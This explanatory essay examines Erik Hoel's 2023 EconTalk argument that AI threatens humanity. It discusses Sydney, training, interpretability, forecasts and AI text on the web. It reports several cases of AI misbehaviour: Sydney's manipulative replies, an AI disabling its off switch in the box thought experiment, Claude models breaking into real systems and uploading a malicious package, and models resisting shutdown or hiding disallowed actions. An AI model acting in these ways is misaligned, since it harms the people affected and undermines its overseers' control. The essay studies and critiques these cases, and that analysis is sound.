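# Erik Hoel's 2023 EconTalk interview on the threat to humanity from AI

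## The interview, the Sydney chatbot and how Hoel explains language models

EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI* (2023) is an 85-minute podcast interview in which the neuroscientist and novelist Erik Hoel argues that artificial intelligence threatens humanity and that the public should press companies to slow its development. The host, the economist Russ Roberts of Shalem College in Jerusalem and Stanford University's Hoover Institution, recorded it on 6 March 2023 and released it on 3 April. Hoel discusses existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The immediate occasion was the very strange behavior of a chatbot that Microsoft had added to its search engine, Bing, a few weeks earlier.

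Hoel earned his doctorate in neuroscience at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he worked on consciousness, meaning subjective experience. He has published a novel, *The Revelations*, and writes a newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. Most of what he says to Roberts comes from two essays he published there in February 2023. *I am Bing, and I am evil* is a call to activism that he wrote in a hurry as reports about the chatbot came in. *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person* followed about a week later and answers objections one at a time.

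In 2014 Roberts interviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom about *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on the dangers of very capable machines, and came away a sceptic. He said on EconTalk (2023) that Hoel was the first person to alarm him about AI. The first essay left him with "a bad feeling in the pit of my stomach". Roberts acknowledged that he was swayed partly by an image of Neanderthals inviting *Homo sapiens* to join them at the fire, which made him readier to hear the analytical arguments.

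Several terms recur in those arguments. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can reason across a very wide range of subjects, as a person can, though Hoel allows that an AGI might be less intelligent than a person. A superintelligence is far more intelligent than any human. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers or users intend. Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to stay running, gain resources and avoid being given new goals.

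### An earlier sceptic

Hoel had once argued that superintelligence was impossible. He published the argument in 2017, basing it on a mathematical result called the "no free lunch" theorem. He told Roberts that when he was a student, his professors had warned him off AI as a field that had made no progress in sixty years.

The theorem concerns averages over every possible problem. Take a program that must guess the next digit in a string of zeros and ones. If all continuations count equally, then for every string on which the guess is right there is another, identical up to that point, on which it is wrong. Every method of guessing is therefore right exactly half the time on average, and a method that does better than that on some strings does worse on others. Hoel reasoned by analogy that a mind would get worse at some tasks as it got better at others. He expected narrow systems, such as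 chess programs, to advance quickly while anything that looked general fell far behind.

In The Intrinsic Perspective, he gives two reasons for dropping the argument. One is that the proof rests on assumptions that do not hold in the real world. The other is that events contradicted it, since training on text prediction produced systems with enormous breadth. The first reason is enough on its own, because not all strings are equally likely in the real world. Sentences and weather have patterns, and a learner that exploits them can improve at nearly everything people care about while getting worse only at predicting noise.

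Hoel also concludes from the second reason that general intelligences must be plentiful among possible minds, since "some of the first things we tried" led to one. This conclusion is shakier because the systems he had in mind all learned from text that people wrote, so they may have borrowed their generality from humans, the one general intelligence already known. If so, they are not independent examples, and it is hard to estimate from them how common general intelligences are.

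### What happened with Sydney

Sydney was Microsoft's internal name for the Bing chatbot. Its most famous conversation was with a reporter from The New York Times, which printed the transcript. The exchange began pleasantly, and the reporter asked about the chatbot's rules. Later replies included the name Sydney, presented as a secret, then declarations of love and repeated claims that the reporter did not really love his wife and should leave her.

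Hoel wrote in the second essay that Sydney did all this "without any prompting to do so". He was more careful with Roberts. He conceded that the reporter "sort of knew the gold that he was getting" and may have encouraged it, but maintained that Sydney had started much of it.

The first essay draws mostly on screenshots users had posted to Reddit. In one, the chatbot insists on the wrong time of day and adds, "You have to obey me, because I am your master." In another, a user asks the chatbot whether it would permanently incapacitate an enemy if that were the only way to stop the enemy's prompt injection attacks (text crafted to override a chatbot's instructions), and it declines to answer. The essay's title, which Roberts had taken for Hoel's joke, is a line from a third screenshot.

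The broad pattern of Sydney's behaviour is not in much doubt, but any single screenshot is weak evidence. Hoel says in a footnote in The Intrinsic Perspective that some of the examples might be hoaxes and that he has "no way to verify them independently". He relied on their number, the variety of users reporting them, and the fact that outlets such as Vice and Forbes had treated them as real. Nobody could check the examples by repeating the conversations, because Microsoft was changing the system while people were still posting about it. Roberts had wondered whether the reporter wrote Sydney's lines himself, which he recognised as about the highest compliment anyone could pay a chatbot.

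Hoel says Microsoft first responded by capping the length of conversations and restricting what the chatbot could say about itself. The cap makes sense because the program takes the whole conversation so far, not just the latest message, as its input and continues it. If the conversation has become melodramatic, the continuation is likely to be melodramatic too. Hoel noticed that many of the worst cases began with questions about Sydney itself, and he suspected a loop in which each strange statement Sydney made about itself prompted another.

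### Rewiring the student

Roberts supposed that when someone asks for a poem about love, the program writes "love is a", looks through the millions of sentences in its database that begin that way, and picks a word that has followed those words before, sometimes a common one and sometimes a surprising one.

Hoel points out that no such table exists. Nor could one work, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10<sup>47</sup> ten-word sequences. Almost any passage of moderate length is therefore new, and the table would have no record of what followed it. Roberts was right that chance is deliberately built into the choice of each word, but the model calculates the probabilities.

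A large language model is a neural network that engineers have trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a program made of many adjustable numerical connections, and its behaviour comes from training and is not written by hand. The connections start at random values. During training, the network receives the opening of a passage and returns a probability for every word that might follow (strictly, for every fragment of a word). The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. If that word was "rose" and the network gave it a probability of 0.02, the error is about 3.9. A probability of 0.2 would give an error of about 1.6.

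Then comes the step that matters. Using the chain rule from calculus, the computer works backwards from the error and finds, for each connection, how the error would change if that connection were slightly stronger or weaker. It adjusts all of them at once:

new value = old value − step size × slope of the error for that connection

This cycle repeats with new passages an immense number of times. The finished model writes by picking a word based on the probabilities it calculates, adding it to the text and running again on the longer text. Chatbots get further training, much of it to make them polite and cooperative.

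Hoel explains this to Roberts with a story about alien neuroscientists who want a child to be good at maths. They give the child a test and watch every neuron while the child takes it. The child gets 50%. The aliens work out which changes to the brain would have produced more right answers, then make those changes without explaining anything to the child. The child retakes the test and gets 100%, then gets 80% on a new test with questions the child has never seen.

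The rise from 50 to 80 reflects a skill that carries over to new questions, while the other 20 points came only from fitting to one set of questions. The aliens installed that skill without ever forming an idea of what it was. They know that the new wiring works but not how. Hoel says engineers are in the same position.

Roberts immediately objected that an essay on the Enlightenment, unlike a maths test, has no right answers. Hoel replied with the example of a Reddit comment. The network is given the first half, and training adjusts its connections until it produces the second half well. The right answer is therefore whatever the commenter wrote. Training rewards a good continuation of a foolish or spiteful comment just as much as one of a sensible comment, which is relevant to Sydney's behaviour.

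The story also misleads in other ways. A child taking the test can already read, count and want things, while an untrained network has only random numbers. The aliens seem wise, but the real procedure just finds a local slope, takes a tiny step and repeats. The brain in the story also encourages Hoel's habit of describing networks as "essentially simulated brains". Neurons did inspire the first artificial networks, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) points to the variety of cells in a real brain and the complexity of its wiring, which networks of identical simple units lack. The analogy still holds on the only point Hoel needs, that optimisation can instil an ability nobody designed.

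### "Just autocomplete"

Hoel argues that a program that only predicts the next word can still be worth worrying about, using a comparison he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI alignment. Evolution optimised humans only to spread their genes, yet nobody would conclude from this that humans are harmless. He adds an example from neuroscience, his own field, in which Karl Friston and others hold that the brain's overall function is to minimise surprise, which sounds no grander than completing text. A simple goal can require complicated machinery. To continue a story well, for example, a network needs some understanding of why people act as they do.

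This defeats the usual form of the objection, because describing what a system was trained to do doesn't limit what it can do. But as Roberts saw, the similarity between autocomplete and some of what brains do is no reason to treat a language model as a brain. Hoel goes too far when he writes that the training target has "absolutely no bearing" on whether a model is dangerous. Evolution selected for bodies that competed and survived, which plausibly contributed to human ambition and violence, while training a model to predict text selects for imitating what people write. These processes would tend to produce different dangers, and a model that slides into the role of a jilted lover looks very much like a product of imitation.

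### Can anyone see inside?

A black box is a system whose outputs people can see but whose inner workings they do not understand. Hoel applies the term to neural networks in two senses. Sometimes he means that understanding lags far behind performance. At other times he makes the stronger claim that understanding is impossible. He tells Roberts that we cannot fundamentally understand these systems "due to rules around complexity", and EconTalk's blurb includes the phrase "rules we can never fully understand". He does not hold to the stronger claim consistently, since in the second essay he allows that better ways of seeing inside the box might arrive one day.

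The weaker version was a fair description of early 2023. An automated project at OpenAI that year could interpret, by its most generous measure, about 1.7% of a model's neurons, the small units that each combine incoming signals into one number. The figure comes from Nick Cammarata, who started the project and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire. He has since changed his mind about what it meant, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the networks had been legible all along and that the field had misread them.

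The misreading concerned neurons that seemed to do several unrelated jobs. The best-known example, in an image-recognition network, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers concluded that networks short of space combine unrelated concepts in the same neurons, and that someone must separate these concepts before studying anything. Cammarata thinks most such neurons started with a single job and expanded from it. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He made preliminary checks on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model (its maker publishes the trained connections, so anyone with enough computing power can run it). He estimates that about 90% of its neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative signals separately, while about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls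 his account a working hypothesis.

Support came the next month from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Fellows programme. Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for John the Evangelist. Facts were spread over many neurons, but most of the neurons involved were related to the fact in question.

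There are good reasons for caution. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues recall a brain-imaging study in which standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They report that the main interpretability methods can also yield plausible explanations of networks with random connections. Their paper predates the work on neurons and does not refute it, but it sets the standard that such work has to meet. Size is another difficulty. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found that a model needs only a small share of its neurons for any given word. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest,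 but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per word, which leaves more to interpret.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In the same report, Chris Potts of Stanford calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% may measure different things, which could explain why they look contradictory. Someone could label nearly every component in a radio and still be unable to explain why it plays music. The neuron results are a promising list of parts, but explaining how those parts together produce a plan or a lie is a much larger job.

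The claim that networks cannot be understood even in principle looks wrong, or at least unsupported. No known rule of complexity forbids understanding a network, and people have begun to do it. The practical claim has held up much better. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding models and towards work that could help safety within months. The reason was urgency, and Lindsey does not say the old aim was hopeless. But part of the urgency is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so they are becoming harder to understand from their outputs while researchers are still learning to study their internal workings.

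### The butler mask

Hoel's other major claim is that "most minds are insane." He tells Roberts that sane minds were hard for evolution to find, and that engineers have done nothing comparable to find them. In his account, a language model can put on any mask, good or evil, and the courteous assistant is a butler mask. It slipped with Sydney in February 2023, and Microsoft hurriedly put it back. He expects nearly every AI that people will deal with to have the same madness underneath.

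Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who takes catastrophic AI risk very seriously, read less into the episode than Hoel did. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, he wrote that his best guess was that the chatbot was "acting out a kind of story it's seen before" and had no goals of its own. He suspected that Microsoft had used less of the training that makes chatbots polite, which might be simple to fix. He thought Bing posed no risk of global catastrophe, and Hoel agreed that Sydney was too incoherent to be a global threat. But Karnofsky was disturbed that he had to guess, because nobody could clearly explain the behavior of a product that a company had released to the public.

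Karnofsky's reading fits the training better, and it also fits Hoel's own metaphor. If the network will wear any mask, then the evil Sydney was a mask too, and no more its true face than the butler is. "Insanity" is a poor name for such a wide range of output, since a model fresh from training on text will continue a recipe or a tax form as readily as a rant. Hoel himself calls Sydney's average output banal.

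Hoel's claim that the unwanted material "still exists" after further training is better supported. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared models before and after extra training, including models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and found that the new behaviour reused functions the neurons already had. They also examined methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about hacking, most of which appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. In the interview, Roberts had remarked that nobody can do brain surgery on a network and take out the sinister part. By late 2026 researchers could do a kind of surgery, finding some of the relevant neurons and using them to steer a model's behaviour, but they mostly still couldn't remove the unwanted material cleanly.

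Hoel's first essay has a version of the worry that doesn't assume a deranged personality hidden in the model. In 2022, users of an image generator came across "Loab", a ghastly female figure whose picture, used as a prompt, led to more and more horrific images. Nobody had known the figure was there until the public had the program. Hoel infers that a large network has odd regions its makers have never explored, and that the wrong prompt may lead into one. This is a much weaker claim than that all such models are mad, and nothing in the later research counts against it.

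Karnofsky expected Bing to become less weird, and warned that this might falsely reassure people. The unwanted behaviour Lindsey listed in December 2026 includes cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. A model could do any of this without declaring love or losing its composure.

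## Whether minds more intelligent than ours would endanger humanity

Sydney was too scattered to carry out a plan. What scares Hoel is a successor that can hold on to a goal. Pieced together from EconTalk and the two essays, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Language models are already more general than any person, because they can give a passable answer on almost any subject. They are less intelligent than an expert, because they are unreliable and make things up.
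2. That second gap may close soon. One could easily imagine AI as intelligent as any living person, or far more so, "by 2025, 2030".
3. Human minds all sit very close together in the space of possible minds. Minds far from ours, and much more intelligent, may be possible too.
4. Intelligence is the most dangerous thing in the universe. Atom bombs are just one of its products.
5. People cannot understand or predict something much more intelligent than they are, and companies have already failed to control weaker systems.

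So humanity should not build rivals that it cannot predict, and certainly not to make money from a search engine.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces the usual argument for extinction to I. J. Good in 1965 and Bostrom in 2014. In this argument, AI improves itself faster and faster in an intelligence explosion, which leads to superintelligence and then lethal misalignment. Hoel finds such an explosion conceivable, but his argument doesn't require one. He would also worry about an AI that took forty years to overtake us. This makes his argument harder to refute, but also vaguer about the outcome. He tells Roberts that more intelligent machines might get rid of us or might merely make us inconsequential, which would not be extinction.

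### Acting intelligently

Roberts had a doubt about this. He said that Sydney's words felt sinister because he had spent a lifetime hearing such words from people and was imagining a person behind them, but that the program wasn't hoping the reporter would leave his wife.

Hoel agreed that people will make this mistake constantly, but said it doesn't affect the danger. He argued that intelligence is a functional concept, meaning that a thing is intelligent because of what it does. A system that acts intelligently is therefore intelligent, whether or not it has any experiences. The exceptions are frauds like the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing "machine" with a person hidden inside. Intelligence differs in this way from a Western town on a film set, which isn't a town because there is nothing behind the saloon door.

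He is surely right about the basic point. A program that checkmates you has beaten you, whatever is or isn't going on inside it. But a model can do well on an exam and still fail at other tasks. The SAT scores that Hoel mentions show only how a model does on SAT questions. Judging its intelligence by what it does requires looking at all kinds of tasks, including those where it fails.

In The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel stretches the idea further: "If it acts like an agent, it is an agent." Sydney acted like a lover for only one conversation. To want something in the functional sense, it would have had to keep pursuing the reporter when circumstances changed and take steps that made success more likely. Roberts was therefore right about Sydney, but his point does not show that a system that does those things would be safe.

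The claim about atom bombs is incomplete. No unintelligent species has built one, but the physicists of the Manhattan Project also needed uranium, factories, a government's money and more than 100,000 workers. Noahpinion, an economics blog, argues that machines more intelligent than people have now arrived and that the world nevertheless "remains much the same". Hoel partly answers this in his first essay, where he argues that software can copy itself, so one escaped AI could become a million, and that every AI is "an army waiting to happen". The copies would still need computers to run on. The danger comes from intelligence together with the means to act, and companies are supplying those means.

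### The other human species

Hoel's most vivid precedent is the extinction of the other human species. He writes in The Intrinsic Perspective that nine human species were alive 300,000 years ago and that all except ours are dead. "We almost certainly killed them," he writes, and he dismisses doubts about this as academic quibbling.

The number nine is uncertain because researchers disagree about which fossils represent separate species. Some had named a skull from Harbin, China, *Homo longi*, but in 2025 its proteins and DNA linked it to the Denisovans, a group already on Hoel's list. The youngest known fossils of *Homo erectus*, from Java, are more than 100,000 years old, and there is no good evidence that our species had reached the island by then.

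Neanderthals support Hoel's argument better. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe, and competition between the two is a leading explanation. But Neanderthals were already few and inbred, the climate was unstable, and archaeologists have found almost no signs of violence between the two groups. The groups also had children together, and people with ancestry from outside Africa carry roughly 2% Neanderthal DNA. Nobody has shown that modern humans exterminated the Neanderthals, let alone every other human species.

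Hoel partly concedes this a few lines later, when he allows that there may have been no war and that we may simply have hunted better until the other species dwindled away. This version is more plausible and supports his argument nearly as well, because losing a competition for food can also drive a species extinct. But the outcome may have had little to do with intelligence, since Hoel tells Roberts that the other species were probably as intelligent as we were, or close to it. That makes their extinction a precedent for competition between similar creatures that want the same caves and reindeer. An AI could compete with people for electricity, land and influence, perhaps fiercely, but fossils aren't evidence of whether it would want to.

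### The parking lot

His comparison with wildlife fits better, since here the gap in intelligence is enormous. People will build a parking lot over an animal's home without hating the animal, and it will never know why. Hoel told Roberts about an injured rabbit he had found outside his door. He felt responsible for it and called an animal rehabilitation service, then went home and ate a pizza with pork on it. The rabbit is a better example than the parking lot because it shows that a more powerful creature's kindness can be sincere but inconsistent, and a weaker creature has no way of knowing whether it will receive that kindness.

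Economist Writing Every Day's *EconTalk Extra on Erik Hoel* (2025) illustrates the worry with wild deer, which people treat without malice but without much regard for each animal's welfare. Deer are an awkward example because people have also helped them multiply. After decades of overhunting, the United States had well under a million white-tailed deer around 1900, but it now has tens of millions because people restricted hunting, killed most of the wolves and planted suburbs full of edible shrubs. Living beside a more intelligent species has devastated some animals and greatly helped others, depending on what people happened to want.

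Deer have never had any influence over what people want, but engineers choose how to train an AI, test the result and can decline to run it. Hoel can reply that training rewards behaviour and that the engineers can't see which goals, if any, they have installed. This is a good reply, and the black-box problem behind it remains. Still, even clumsy influence over an AI's motives is much more than the deer had over ours. Although the analogy shows that an AI's indifference would be enough to ruin us, it gives no reason to expect that indifference.

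### Moving a box

Hoel gives another example, in which someone tells a very intelligent AI, which he calls Sydney 12.0, to move a box across a room. Losing power would stop the AI from finishing, so it has a reason to stay running even though nobody gave it any wish to survive. Its user could also stop it by giving it a different order, so it has a reason to get away from the user. These reasons don't depend on the task, and would also apply if the AI were running a paperclip factory. Hoel thinks this pattern, called instrumental convergence, is what makes such systems so hard to control.

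A little arithmetic shows what he is taking for granted. Say the AI has a 99% chance of moving the box if it leaves its off switch alone, and a 99.9% chance if it disables the switch first. It will disable the switch whenever

(0.999 − 0.99) × value of moving the box > cost of disabling the switch

where both the value and the cost are what they are to the AI. Hoel's example sets the cost at zero, so any gain at all, however tiny, justifies the sabotage. The hidden assumption is that the AI pursues its goal without limit. Nothing else matters to it, and no chance of success is ever high enough. Give it a modest aversion to defying its user, or let it be satisfied with a 95% chance, and it just moves the box. (There is also a comic flaw in Hoel's version. An AI that gets as far away from its user as possible has probably left the box behind.)

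A weaker version of the worry remains. An AI can be dangerous without being malicious if its concerns other than the job are weak enough. Engineers can't set the strength of the aversion in a trained model by entering a number. They have to train the aversion in, and they have no reliable way to check how strong it is. It must also hold when the job is much more important than a box, or takes months, which makes an interruption likely.

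Hoel thinks Marvin Minsky, the MIT computer scientist and Turing Award winner, was the first person to make this argument, which is about half right. In their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit Minsky with suggesting that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. The general argument, including the part about protecting one's goals from change, came later, from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and from Bostrom, who named instrumental convergence in 2012.

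The Riemann hypothesis was proved with the help of AI in November 2026, and no AI took over the Earth's resources to do it. It would be unfair to call this a refutation of Minsky, because he was imagining a program whose only goal was the proof, and there is no sign that anyone built one. But it does show that a machine able to settle such a question doesn't have to be that kind of relentless agent, though it was once natural to suppose that it would.

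AI models have acted recklessly on a smaller scale. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

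Anthropic was assessing its own product, though its findings were unfavorable. The incidents support half of the box example. The models carried on when they should have stopped, as expected when continuing carries little penalty, but they did so because they pursued the assigned task too aggressively, not because they planned to escape new orders. In some laboratory tests, models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down so that they could finish a task, though how often depended heavily on their instructions.

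### Cowen asks for a model

In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen of George Mason University argued on the same podcast that people who expect AI to destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case, according to the episode description he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023). He told Roberts that he had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end, and that twenty years of serious discussion had not produced one. Epidemics and climate change have models, so people can debate the assumptions and test the results against data.

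This was an overstatement. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had already broken the case for catastrophe into six steps and put a probability on each, and other researchers had modelled how quickly AI might improve. But Carlsmith's probabilities were his own judgements, with no record of past catastrophes to fit them to, so a weaker form of Cowen's complaint still holds. It is especially awkward for Hoel, who repeatedly compares AI to climate change. His first essay gives projections of warming by 2100, but he has no comparable projections for AI.

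Hoel had said two months earlier that he wouldn't offer a detailed story because people who hear about, for example, an AI that turns everyone into paperclips start quibbling over the particulars. He prefers to defend the broad concern. In the first essay, he says that early fears about other threats, such as the fear that a nuclear weapon would set the atmosphere on fire, were also debatable, but that the specifics didn't matter in the end.

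There is some logic in this. A broad claim is always at least as probable as any single scenario that would make it true, so refuting the paperclip scenario doesn't refute the broad claim. But the burning atmosphere is a bad example. Physicists at Los Alamos took that fear seriously enough to calculate whether the reaction could sustain itself, and they found that it could not. The specifics mattered a great deal, and the physicists could check them because somebody had stated them.

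Nobody can check Hoel's broad claim in the same way. He tells Roberts that AI might become a problem in five years or in fifty, and in the second essay he allows a century. He writes that even certainty that AI is nowhere near surpassing us would only postpone the problem. No number of years without harm from AI would count against this claim. It may be a good enough reason to take precautions, but nobody can use it to judge how large the danger is or whether it is growing. Parts of the argument are easier to test, beginning with the dates.

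### The forecast so far

Hoel said one could easily imagine AI becoming more intelligent than humans between 2025 and 2030. The year 2025 was too early. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, AI at the end of that year was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. About four years of Hoel's range remain.

AI's progress in mathematics then became very fast. In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions, which mathematicians had chosen because they were unlikely to be in the training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly the same distance apart.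 By August OpenAI had solved ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) remarked that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. The Riemann proof came three months later.

Hoel responded to the Erdős result with a sceptical essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, *Dumbo Could Already Fly*. He called the result historic but complained that OpenAI had not checked whether older models could do the same. The mathematician Xiao Ma had got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already publicly available, to produce the disproof by telling it that one was known, asking for a few profound ideas and having it develop one of them. Perhaps the new model had only managed without the hint, as Dumbo learns to fly without his magic feather.

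This is a fair criticism of how companies advertise progress, but an odd reason for reassurance. If Hoel is right, a model on sale to the public had an important ability that nobody had noticed, which is much like what had frightened him about Loab and Sydney.

He also wrote in May that AI had not truly surpassed good human experts at most of the work in any broad field, including programming. If AI was so close, he asked, "why aren't tons more math problems falling right now?" Within months, many more were being solved, and his statement no longer fits mathematics well.

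Progress may be slower in other fields. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof, but there is no comparable test for a novel or a peace plan. Hoel had raised a similar possibility in May, adding that it may also matter whether a machine can search through the possible answers.

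If they are right, the second premise will come true one subject at a time, and AI could outdo every living mathematician while remaining a mediocre diplomat. That is less alarming than a single mind that is better at everything, but it isn't necessarily safe, because some dangerous skills have results that can be verified. For example, a model can practise breaking into computers because each attempt either works or doesn't.

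Better capabilities haven't settled the argument with Cowen either. In July 2026 he told an audience at Google DeepMind that he was "completely willing to accept" that there is strong, very powerful AI (Cowen 2026, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*). Yet The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as never having been convinced that AI will "rise up and destroy the world". Someone can accept nearly everything Hoel says about how capable machines will become and still reject his conclusion, because the disagreement is about what such machines would do. Mathematics results provide little evidence about that. The cybersecurity incidents, which provide more, support a fear of careless agents better than a fear of rivals to our species.

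Hoel has wavered more about the pace of AI than about its dangers. Headings in The Intrinsic Perspective (2025) described GPT-5's debut as "slop" and AI as entering its "scheming vizier phase". In May 2026 he thought AI might surpass most or even all humans intellectually within a few years, but he was most hesitant about the next step, in which AI rapidly improves itself into a superintelligence. By 15 September he was concerned enough about that step to publish *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment*, an essay subtitled "It's time to ban smart machines making smarter machines".

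## What Hoel feared for culture and for human standing

Hoel also expects nonlethal harm from AI. On EconTalk he predicted "data pollution," in which language models would produce comments, tweets and articles with so little effort that junk would swamp the internet. He said he would not be shocked if 95% of online writing were junk from these models within five years, or by March 2028. He offered this as an example of how easily people get a new technology wrong, not as a reason to stop AI.

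### How much of the web comes from AI

The best measurement is by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran detection software on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, sampled across 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimated the software's false alarm rate from the 2019 pages, since almost nobody was publishing AI text then, and used text of known origin to measure how much AI writing it missed. After correcting for both errors, they estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year until early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 a year since.

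At that pace it would reach about 37% by March 2028. To reach 95%, it would have to rise by about 45 points a year.

This is a little unfair to Hoel, because the archive includes many old pages and he was probably thinking of new ones. But the figures for new pages are also far below 95%. Dolezal and colleagues, whose abstract appears in drwebdomain.blog's *New Research* (2026), classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* (2026) gives about 34% for English pages published since ChatGPT came out, and only 9% for English pages of any age. That 9% is surprisingly low compared with the 24%, because both studies used Common Crawl and the same detector. Pew reported the detector's raw results, while Visokay and colleagues corrected theirs and left out very short pages, but these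 differences may not explain the whole gap. None of the studies covers much of social media, where Hoel expected a lot of the sludge to go.

These figures don't measure junk, either. Nearly four-fifths of the increase that Visokay and colleagues found came from the least-linked parts of the web, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a German hair salon. A salon owner who has a chatbot tidy up a page about opening hours hasn't polluted anything, and people were writing plenty of junk before 2022. But Hoel's description of readers retreating to a few big sites to escape the spam fits the pattern, since AI text was on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group of sites and 11.6% in the most-linked.

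Pew's counts of particular words and punctuation are more relevant to Hoel's concern, because they show more of the web starting to sound the same, whether the writing is good or bad. Since 2023, em dashes have become about twice as common online, and words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "testament", about three times as common.

Hoel's later criticism was more about this than about the volume of AI content. In a 2024 essay for The New York Times, he complained of chatbot phrases in scientific peer reviews and AI-generated videos for toddlers. A year later, when ChatGPT users were redrawing their family photographs in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, he warned of a "semantic apocalypse". A word seems to lose its meaning when you repeat it often enough, and he thought easy imitation could do the same to an artist's style. The blogger Scott Alexander replied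 that people have always grown used to wonders once they became common, and that it is up to us to keep paying attention to them. Alexander may be right about what a viewer should do, but that is little help to an illustrator whose style anyone can now copy with software. Hoel's worry doesn't depend on the 95% forecast, since a style can lose its meaning even while AI accounts for a small share of online content.

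### False alarms

Roberts was more troubled by not knowing whether a person or an AI had written something. He had seen a poem on Twitter that he was sure a person had written and credited to ChatGPT to avoid taking responsibility for it. Hoel said statistical methods could supposedly identify AI text in longer samples, but doubted they were accurate enough to avoid false positives.

His doubt is easier to see with numbers. Say a university checks 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. Its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

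100 × 0.90 = 90 correct accusations

900 × 0.05 = 45 false accusations

The university accuses 135 students, and a third of them are innocent. If AI had written only ten of the essays, the same detector would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag about fifty others. Most of the accused students would then be innocent, even though the detector is just as accurate.

Detectors have improved a great deal since the interview. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on passages of many kinds and lengths. The commercial detectors did better, and the best, Pangram, had false-positive and false-negative rates close to zero. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the university in the example would accuse four or five innocent students instead of 45. People can also be good at detecting AI writing. In another 2025 study,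 Jenna Russell and colleagues asked five people who often used chatbots for writing to judge 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong about only one.

Roberts was too pessimistic when he said there was no way to know whether AI had written something. But results on test passages don't carry over to all kinds of writing. Visokay and colleagues found that an open version of Pangram raised fewer false alarms than a rival detector, Binoculars, on government and university sites but more on .com sites. Binoculars caught only about 15% of the AI text in their non-English test. They also found that the open and commercial versions of Pangram tend to make the same mistakes, so a teacher can't use one as an independent check on the other. Even a perfect detector couldn't distinguish a student who had cheated from one who had asked a chatbot to fix the grammar.

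### Second best at everything

Hoel told Roberts that he was uncomfortable with his children growing up among entities that surpass them at everything. People cope with meeting someone smarter, he said, because everyone has something of their own to be good at or contribute. A vastly more intelligent machine could take even that away, and could hold a more empathetic conversation than any person just by mimicking empathy.

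The example of empathy is weaker than it looks. In 2025 Matan Rubin and colleagues published nine studies, with more than 6,000 participants, in which people rated supportive messages from an AI as more empathetic when they believed a person had written them. People who want sympathy partly want somebody to have taken the trouble, and a machine can't provide that by choosing better words. It could still give the impression that somebody had, to anyone who didn't know it was a machine.

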